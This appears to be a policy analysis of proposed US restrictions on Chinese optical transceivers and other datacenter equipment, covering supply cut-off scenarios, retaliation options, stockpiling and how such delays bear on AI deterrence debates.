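Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) first reported the planned ban in early August. Officials hoped to publish a ban on new Chinese models within the year, but the FCC could still change or shelve it. Hendel and Desrochers (2026), in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, reported that industry officials worried about how many kinds of network component the ban would cover. The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* describes the transceiver plan as a narrower version of a draft covering datacenter devices in general.

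Investors expected sales to move from Chinese to American companies. By the end of that week Innolight's shares had fallen 10 per cent and Coherent's had risen 17 per cent, according to Quinn.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include hyperscalers and optics companies, wrote to the FCC on 13 August asking it not to list transceivers. Some weeks after the Reuters story, Microsoft and a handful of other firms took their concerns to officials from the National Security Council and the White House science office, according to a later Reuters report in ChinaTechNews, *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026). The companies warned that a ban would slow datacenter construction and so weaken the American lead over China in AI. The industry's longest public estimate, from vendors who spoke to Fierce Network, is that moving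 the whole supply chain to the United States could take ten years.

The companies have made their case mostly in private. Quinn found that by 21 September no individual hyperscaler, switch maker or optics company had filed comments on transceivers in the FCC's proceeding, so outsiders cannot check any figures the companies may have given the White House.

In October the investment bank Morgan Stanley told clients that the administration was considering banning only Chinese modules that carry 3.2 terabits a second. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed that this threshold was under discussion. Factories are unlikely to make these modules in large numbers before 2028, and widespread installation should follow in 2029.

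A ban on all new models would still allow the 800G and 1.6T modules that the FCC has already approved. But manufacturers keep redesigning these modules to use newer processors or fewer lasers, and the ban would block the redesigned versions. The 3.2T threshold would allow them. It would also give American manufacturers two to three years to expand, which is about how long the vendors think it would take to build a plant in a rush.

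That time is useful only if manufacturers start building before the deadline, and a leaked draft gives them little reason to. A published rule with a distant start date would give them more confidence, though they might still worry that Washington would reverse it.

No such rule had appeared by early December. Taiwan's United Daily News reported around the end of November that the FCC had not formally listed Chinese transceivers. It also reported that the Chinese laser maker Yuanjie plans to spend up to 1.2 billion yuan on a new production line, its fourth expansion this year. Yuanjie says it bases its plans on customers' orders, so the threat of a ban has evidently not stopped those orders. If officials publish the rule this year, as planned, it would arrive just before the trade truce with China expires on 10 January.

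### The Pentagon's list and the September bill

In June the Pentagon added Innolight to its 1260H list, named after a section of the defence act for 2021. The resulting restrictions apply only to the Pentagon. Since the end of June 2026 it may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from mid-2027 it may not buy their finished goods through third parties. The law makes an exception for components, so the restrictions probably do not cover an Innolight module inside a cloud company's switch.

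A bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill in September that would go a little further by barring the federal government from equipping its sensitive systems with Chinese-made transceivers. If the bill covers cloud services, Amazon and Microsoft could comply by reserving non-Chinese transceivers for the data halls that serve the government. Non-Chinese manufacturers already sell up to 27 per cent of the fastest transceivers, which should be enough for a small part of the market. The bill would protect the most sensitive systems at far lower cost than an import ban, but it would do little to reduce the wider dependence on Chinese factories.

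Some lawmakers still want the broader ban, and the House Select Committee on China urged the FCC to go ahead with it after the November report on Microsoft's lobbying.

### Grid equipment, carriers and test laboratories

The FCC has no obvious authority over plain transformers, because they contain no digital electronics. The White House can act on such equipment by declaring a national emergency, as it did in 2026 over foreign-made grid equipment. By October, the Energy Department was taking outside advice on securing the bulk-power system, the high-voltage part of the grid.

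President Trump tried this once before, with a May 2020 order that let the government block purchases of bulk-power equipment from suppliers under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. The Energy Department used it in December 2020 to bar utilities that serve important military sites from buying certain Chinese equipment. President Biden suspended the order a month later, and the department withdrew its ban in April 2021. Because the ban lasted only about four months, utilities and transformer makers have a reason to wait before changing suppliers.

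Waits for large transformers already exceed two years, so a broad ban on Chinese units would delay some new substations, even though China supplies only a minority of American imports. A ban limited to remotely controllable equipment would address the fear of sabotage without restricting plain transformers.

The FCC is also considering whether to stop Chinese carriers from running datacenters in the United States and connecting to American networks, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos endureció su ofensiva contra China* (2026). On 19 November it barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, among others, from getting American phone numbers directly. It announced the decision hours after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, so warmer diplomacy has not stopped the FCC from adding restrictions.

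A rule on testing laboratories could affect more products than any of these. From December 2028 the FCC will recognise only laboratories in the United States and in countries with which it has reciprocal agreements. Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) reports that 82.3 per cent of testing now takes place in China. If the number of tests stays the same, laboratories elsewhere will have to do at least 5.6 times as much work as now. American manufacturers will also compete for time at those laboratories.

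### The case for a transceiver ban

Swarztrauber, the former FCC adviser, bases much of his case on Huawei. Small American carriers installed its equipment in rural networks before Washington decided it was dangerous, and the government is still paying to replace it. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion and later raised the total to about $5 billion. He argues that blocking Chinese transceivers now would avoid a similar cost.

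The comparison exaggerates the cost of removing transceivers. Carriers expect to keep radio mast equipment for many years, but a technician can swap a pluggable module in minutes, and datacenter operators buy new ones with each generation of hardware. The loss of factories would be hard to undo. If Innolight and Eoptolink also win most of the orders for 3.2T modules, their rivals will have less money and experience for the generation after that.

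Supporters also expect a ban to bring investment. Applied Optoelectronics' expansion in Texas will add 400,000 square feet of factory space, and Lumentum is preparing a site in North Carolina. But Swarztrauber himself attributes this growth to booming demand, so it does not show that a ban is necessary.

Under the earlier bans, the government had by late November granted conditional approvals to 71 companies, which had together promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 American jobs, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). That averages about 66 jobs and $62 million a company, less than a tenth of what Innolight plans to spend on its plant in Vietnam. The companies made these promises when they needed permission to keep selling, and some may have planned the same factories anyway. Nobody will know for a year or two how much they build.

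### The case against it

Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint, told clients that cutting off Chinese optics would raise hyperscalers' costs and leave their accelerators underused. ITI also argues that chips would sit idle. The router ban partly supports their argument. The FCC listed foreign routers in March 2026, and by mid-May it had granted AT&T a waiver allowing already approved routers to use different parts. The cable industry's trade association and the manufacturer Sercomm won similar one-year waivers in June. The FCC cited unavoidable supply shortages and the need to prevent gaps in broadband service.

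The waivers show how a ban on new models can hurt buyers even though existing models stay legal. When a chip runs short, a manufacturer normally redesigns the product to use a different one, but the ban prevents that. Transceiver makers face shortages of lasers and other parts, so they would soon run into the same problem.

The router episode also shows that officials back down when supplies are at risk, as they did then within eight weeks. BGR's *The Latest FCC Ban Is Going After Scam Callers* (2026) notes that the government has withdrawn parts of the drone restrictions as well. Reviews of applications for conditional approval now take 24 days on average, down from 40. Faster reviews would help a company like Coherent import modules from Malaysia but would not give it more production lines. To avoid a shortage of the fastest modules, officials would have to approve Chinese makers too or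 postpone the ban.

Higher prices for parts matter less than shortages of them. A 25 per cent premium for American-made modules would add only a little over 1 per cent to the cost of a gigawatt site, which is less than the owner would lose if the finished site stood idle for a month. In a severe shortage, though, the premium could rise far above 25 per cent.

Critics are right that China retaliates, although its responses to the Covered List have been fairly small. The Next Web reports that on 5 August, a day after news of the draft transceiver ban, China began reviewing exports of drones and drone parts to the United States case by case. It barred an American company, Compliance Testing, from doing business in China for working with the FCC. It also stopped American companies from doing follow-up factory inspections for China's product-safety certificate. Beijing presented the measures as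 a response to the FCC's drone ban and to a trade blacklisting of 43 Chinese companies.

After the November vote on phone numbers, China's commerce ministry again threatened countermeasures. None of these steps stopped any shipment of parts that datacenters need. But Innolight earns most of its revenue in the United States, so a transceiver ban would hurt a leading Chinese company far more than the phone-number rule did. Beijing might therefore respond more strongly.

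### How Europe and China restrict foreign equipment

The European Union has moved more slowly and left most decisions to national governments. In 2020 its members agreed on recommended measures for 5G networks, including limits on high-risk suppliers, but only some countries applied them to Huawei and ZTE. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU make such limits binding. Lithuania's rule is closer to the American one on inverters. Since 2025 it has barred Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery sites. Owners can keep the Chinese hardware if they cut that connection, so the rule costs much less than an import ban.

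China usually acts against particular products after a security review, and it publishes little of its reasoning. In 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory maker Micron. In August 2026 it opened a security review of imported printing software and office equipment. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had also ordered state-funded datacenters to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects that were less than 30 per cent complete. Like the proposed American transceiver ban, that order favours domestic suppliers that cannot yet meet demand. But it applies to state-funded projects, while the American ban would apply to every private buyer.

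## What would happen if one side cut off supplies?

If China stopped selling optical transceivers, American companies' existing datacenters would keep running, but new ones would open late. The delay would depend on inventories and on how fast other makers could expand production. Washington could respond by withholding processors, and companies in both countries would lose billions of dollars in sales. Some writers on AI strategy think even a few months' delay could matter a great deal once AI systems do most AI research.

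### The forms a cut-off could take

A government can do much of the damage of a ban by delaying export licences. It approves some orders, asks more questions about others and never announces a refusal, so buyers cannot easily prove that it broke a promise. Washington is still complaining about this a year after the Busan truce. In early November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged China to carry out its commitments "fully and immediately", according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). A former senior American official told the newspaper that the Treasury and the White House track China's promises, and that some officials think it has delivered too little. The vagueness also has a drawback for Beijing, because a buyer who is unsure whether a delay is a punishment cannot tell which concession would end it.

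A government can also refuse only certain buyers. China still bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony for American military use but licenses sales to other customers. It also restricts rare-earth exports to Japan, and BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that it is not yet clear whether Japan will get the same relief as the United States. Under the American rule of 19 November, a Malaysian datacenter may get a licence for Nvidia accelerators if it serves local customers, but it will struggle to get one if it rents large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

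Cutting off only some buyers requires other countries' help, because buyers who still get supplies can resell them. The Commerce Department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Companies often go further than the rules require. Within days of the November rule, at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia, and bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian datacenter that would serve TikTok's owner, ByteDance (The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*).

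A full embargo does more damage and leaves no doubt about who ordered it. But Chinese makers sell most of their fastest modules abroad, so an embargo on every country would nearly end their best business. An embargo on the United States alone would cost them less, but more modules would reach American buyers through other countries.

A war or blockade would stop the supply of many parts at once, including most accelerators. Trade concessions could end a threat to cut off supplies but not a war or blockade, so the only protection is to have stocks or factories elsewhere.

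### An illustrative transceiver cut-off

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a buyer needs 100 transceivers a month, gets 60 of them from China and holds 300 in stock. China stops all its sales. Other makers still supply 40 a month, and from the first month they add 3 units to their monthly output every month. The shortfall in month n is then

60 − 3n

The shortfall is 57 units in the first month and shrinks by three units a month until it reaches zero in the twentieth, for a total of 570. The first six months use 297 of the 300 units in stock, so the stock runs out early in the seventh. The buyer goes without the remaining 270 units, which is 2.7 months of building at the planned rate. In the seventh and eighth months, when the shortage is worst, it can build at only 64 per cent of that rate.

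Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Case | Months until the gap closes | Total shortfall | Units lost after using the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 570 | 270 |
| No stock | 20 | 570 | 570 |
| A quarter of the Chinese units still arrive through third countries | 15 | 315 | 15 |
| The buyer's needs grow by 1 unit a month | 30 | 870 | 570 |
| Other makers need six months before they can expand | 26 | 930 | 630 |
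| Other makers add only 1.5 units a month | 40 | 1,170 | 870 |

Halving the speed at which rivals expand roughly doubles the shortfall but more than triples the loss, because the buyer's stock covers 300 units either way. A modest leak in the cutoff almost removes the loss. Slow licensing would do even less harm. If shipments stopped for five months, about as long as the wafer maker AXT waited for its first permits in 2025, the buyer would use 255 units of stock and lose nothing. Without stock, it would have to delay 255 units' worth of building.

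The most worrying assumption is the one about demand. If the buyer's needs grew by 3 units a month, or 36 per cent in the first year, rivals adding 3 units a month would never close the gap. Real demand for 800G modules is growing faster than that. Rivals are also expanding quickly, but they would have to both keep up with demand and replace the Chinese makers' output.

Evidence on how quickly buyers switch suppliers is mixed. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research showing that American firms hit by tariffs in the 2018–19 trade conflict took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. Those firms could still buy from China at a higher price, so they were under less pressure to switch than they would be in an embargo. In 2025, when tariffs were much higher, American imports from China fell by about $130 billion, and other suppliers replaced roughly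 two-thirds of that within the year. But many of those suppliers probably had spare capacity, which transceiver makers don't have. Counterpoint Research expects that restricting Chinese modules would delay new AI clusters by several quarters, which is closer to the bad outcomes in the table than to the one in its first row.

At the 2025 pace of American construction, 2.7 months of building is about 1.9 gigawatts, or roughly two of the largest sites.

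### How each side could retaliate

If China embargoed modules, the obvious US response would be to withhold American digital signal processors (DSPs). That would stop Chinese makers from building most fast modules for anyone, including European buyers. Broadcom and Marvell would also lose sales. Chinese firms build most of the world's modules, so they probably buy most of the DSPs, and other assemblers could not use the surplus until they opened new production lines.

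Beijing could then stop exports of indium phosphide wafers and isolators. Cignal AI considers China's rare-earth controls strong leverage that could cut off isolators and indium phosphide production. A shortage of either would slow the expansion of Western makers. In the example, a ban that halved their expansion would raise the buyer's loss from 270 units to 870. If it stopped their expansion entirely, the gap would never close. But the same shortages would also affect the foreign plants of Innolight, China's largest transceiver company, so Beijing would be giving up much of Innolight's foreign business to hurt its rivals.

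The United States has less left to withhold in accelerators because it already bars China from the best ones. The November rule took away much of what remained, the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). A week later, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the ministry instead extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban.

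That restraint may not last, since the rule has yet to take full effect. Some datacenters that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The main Chinese suspensions end before that deadline.

The US government has also held back. It exempted optical modules from its 2025 tariffs, and after the Busan truce the Commerce Department shelved a set of import restrictions, including one on Chinese datacenter equipment. Cignal AI cites both as reasons to doubt that the transceiver ban will happen.

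Innolight gets about 61 per cent of its revenue from the United States, and Eoptolink gets 78 per cent from customers outside China, according to *Can the U.S. and China really ‘wall off’ AI?*, a Laser Focus World article by an investor in the industry. By a rough estimate, the two would lose close to $10 billion a year at early-2026 rates if Innolight lost its American sales and Eoptolink all its foreign ones. On the American side, a year's delay to 1.9 gigawatts of datacenter capacity would cost owners up to $14 billion in capital by Epoch AI's model, if they had already bought everything except the transceivers.

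### Is it mutually assured destruction?

Cignal AI uses that phrase for the transceiver trade, but in the same sentence it calls American leverage limited and says the United States could not respond if China withheld key parts. These claims are hard to reconcile, because destruction is mutual only if both sides can inflict it. The evidence about DSPs suggests that both can, which supports the phrase but not the claim that the United States could not respond.

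Comparing a transceiver embargo to nuclear deterrence exaggerates the damage. Nuclear deterrence works because neither country could survive a full exchange. A transceiver embargo would leave existing datacenters running and take months to have its full effect, and either government could reverse it. Both sides would also lose similar amounts, which they could bear. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $750 billion a year, according to Investing News Network's *Pax Silica* (2026), so a $14 billion loss would be about 2 per cent of it. The loss would hurt Innolight far more, but the Chinese government could afford to support the company. Because both sides could survive the damage, a government may be more willing to try a limited cut-off than to use a nuclear weapon.

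Which side a cutoff would favour depends on the part and on how long the dispute lasts. Chinese module makers would lose sales from the first month. An American buyer with three months' stock, like the one in the example, could keep building on schedule for half a year, but real buyers probably hold less. With no stock, that buyer would get only 43 of the 100 units it needed in the first month. A short dispute would therefore favour China, at least until American buyers build up stocks. A dispute lasting two or three years would favour the United States, because Western and South-east Asian factories could replace much of the assembly, while Chinese chipmakers still could not match the best American processors.

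Wafers and rare earths would shift the balance back towards China, since new refineries and crystal-growing plants also take years to build. China's export controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), which gives Beijing some reason for confidence. But those controls stopped car factories, which employ many voters. Delayed datacenters would mostly hurt a few rich companies, and Washington could tolerate that for longer.

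The Chinese state newspaper Global Times argues that American restrictions on transceivers would hurt American AI development before anyone else's. That is probably true for the first year, but it may not hold by the third, when Innolight's rivals would have taken much of its business.

### What is a delay of months worth?

The November rule gives early evidence of how losing computing power affects AI developers. The advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that overseas datacenters supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access could make a future model take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its datacenter plans.

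Lin reports larger delays at smaller companies. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but a source told Reuters the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot's major releases come about six months apart, and a person familiar with the company said the interval could grow to more than a year if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. The rule is not the only cause of the delays, because Zhipu was already behind schedule and American developers have also been stopping Chinese companies from training on their models' outputs.

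How much such delays matter strategically depends on how AI develops. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that they could matter enormously because of the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The paper describes the most likely route to it as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If this made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year, and a delay of 2.7 months would then mean losing about 27 months of progress at the old pace.

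*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it reach superintelligence alone, perhaps by tampering with training, launching cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants or, at the extreme, firing missiles at datacenters. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and compares it to nuclear deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Withholding parts would be milder than sabotage because it kills nobody and can be undone.

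A cutoff would also be slower, so it would be a poor way to stop a recursion already under way. David Abecassis, one of the critics, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. In that case the chips already installed would be enough to complete it, so a ban on new parts would have no effect. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years. Even on that timeline, a buyer with the stock in the example would not slow down until the seventh month.

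Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the MAIM argument into three steps in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. China must expect American superintelligence to strip it of power, it must then attack American AI projects hard enough to delay them by at least six months, and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts the chances at about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the steps before it, which gives about 25 per cent for all three. The numbers are personal judgements, but they show that the threat depends on several uncertain steps all holding.

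Delaney's most important point for supply cut-offs is that the gap between the two countries matters more than when either reaches a given level. A three-month delay halves a six-month lead if the rival keeps going, but leaves it unchanged if the rival slows down equally. Late hardware has a weaker effect than this, because developers can keep improving their models on the chips they have. In the first row of the table, the buyer still installs 1,730 of the 2,000 units it wanted over 20 months, a loss of 13.5 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output of computing power in 2026 is roughly 200 times Huawei's, so a loss of that size would hardly narrow the gap in hardware.

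Losing Taiwan would matter much more. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a Chinese invasion would damage Western AI far more than Chinese AI and could give China a decisive advantage. The first claim is sound, because almost all the growth in Western computing depends on Taiwan's factories. The second looks too strong for the next few years, because chips already installed would keep working and, at its 2026 pace, Huawei would need about two centuries to match one year of Nvidia's output. China would gain the advantage only if it expanded production enormously or the West were cut off for many years.

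### Could supply control back an agreement on AI?

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to dangerous AI development because they think a treaty that nobody can verify would be toothless, and that states would break it unless they feared force. Cutting off supplies is a penalty short of force. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the size of new AI datacenters, for example, each could stop selling parts to the other as soon as it found a violation. The current truce already works this way on a smaller issue, since Washington can restore its blacklist rule if Beijing restores its mineral controls, and vice versa.

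Such an agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest location features on chips and inspections, some by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. Trade would also provide some information, because a company that makes hundreds of thousands of transceivers for one customer knows roughly how much that customer is building, though it might not know what the datacenter is for.

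The penalty would also have to come early enough. Withholding parts hinders expansion, so it could help enforce a limit on new sites but not on how a country uses its existing ones. A government close to superintelligence might not care about losing next year's transceivers. Delaney notes that ordinary international pressure would no longer restrain a country with unrivalled dominance, so an agreement backed by trade would have to take effect well before any country reached that position.

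Cutting off supplies works as a penalty only while both sides remain dependent, so each stockpile or new factory weakens the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile defences and limited them by treaty in 1972, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that treaty when they argue against burying datacenters underground, yet they also want countries to make their own advanced chips. Both recommendations are reasonable, but the second would leave China with less to threaten. Governments would probably choose self-sufficiency over an agreement that requires them to stay vulnerable, especially as neither side trusts the other to use its leverage only against violations.

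Critics doubt that threats would restrain a determined rival. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues argue that a state which stops its AI project loses as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. This objection is stronger for supply cut-offs, which would only slow the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that early, limited steps still show a rival how seriously others take its project and force it to spend money on protecting itself. Cutting off parts seems better suited to sending that signal than to stopping a project.

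### Stockpiles and joint purchasing

Buyers would need a stock of 5.7 months' use to cover the whole shortfall in the first row of the table. At early-2026 prices, it would cost American buyers about $6 billion if they take 38 per cent of world sales, or about $9 billion if they take 60 per cent. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the price of a one-gigawatt site.

Buyers can find the money for a stockpile more easily than the modules. While makers cannot meet demand, storing modules delays datacenters now to prevent delays later. Buyers who set aside a tenth of their purchases would need almost five years to fill the stockpile, and by then many would want 3.2T modules. The main exception is a site that is waiting for electricity, because its owner gives up little by holding modules. Amazon already holds racks that it cannot yet power.

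Isolators, wafers and refined metals are better to stockpile than finished modules. They cost far less, and the metals do not go out of date. A stock of isolators held by makers outside China would also help them keep expanding quickly, and the speed of their expansion matters more than anything else in the table. If the stock kept their expansion at 3 units a month rather than 1.5, it would save the buyer 600 units.

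Joint purchasing could also help. In an embargo, hyperscalers would bid against one another for the few non-Chinese modules, which would raise prices without adding supply. A group of buyers could instead share the available modules. Before any crisis, it could guarantee orders to companies such as Fabrinet that hesitate to build new lines. But members would give up some advantage over their competitors, so a large hyperscaler that expected to win the bidding would have little reason to join. Governments could offer guarantees themselves, as the Pentagon did when it set a minimum price for MP Materials' neodymium.

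### Pax Silica and the position of other buyers

The main allied grouping is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies for AI. It had 24 signatories by July 2026, according to Investing News Network. Together, members control much of the supply chain, including South Korean memory, Dutch lithography machines, Australian rare earths and Japanese light-sensitive chemicals for printing chips. Taiwan has a separate agreement with Washington. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the group as more transactional than earlier American coalitions, with members chosen for what they can contribute. At least three members have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds.

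None of this obliges members to share supplies in a crisis. The declaration is a political statement with no legal force, as the European Commission confirmed with the State Department, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The funding is also small. The United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco around the start of December, with a proposed fund of $250 million and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, according to *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) from Bureaucracy Times, a small news site. If spent entirely on transceivers, the $250 million would buy about three days of world sales.

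The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration in June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this as strengthening supply chains and creating business for European companies. Before the signing, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united front towards Washington, while France and several other member states asked whether joining would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticises the Commission for joining without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment.

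France's question would become urgent if a cut-off targeted only the United States. European buyers could keep buying from Innolight, perhaps at lower prices, because Innolight would have lost its largest market. Washington would want them to leave non-Chinese modules to American companies and to stop traders from reselling Chinese ones. Beijing could threaten to end European supplies if they helped. Europe would be vulnerable to both countries because it depends on China for refined minerals and plans to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under its trade agreement with Washington. Its strongest asset is ASML, which both countries' chipmakers need, but a Dutch refusal to sell to American allies would damage Europe's own chip supply.

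Japan is in a weaker position because Chinese restrictions already apply to it, though it makes lasers and indium phosphide wafers that both Chinese and American firms want. Buyers in South-east Asia can get Chinese modules, but Washington now decides whether many of these buyers can get the accelerators to use with the modules.
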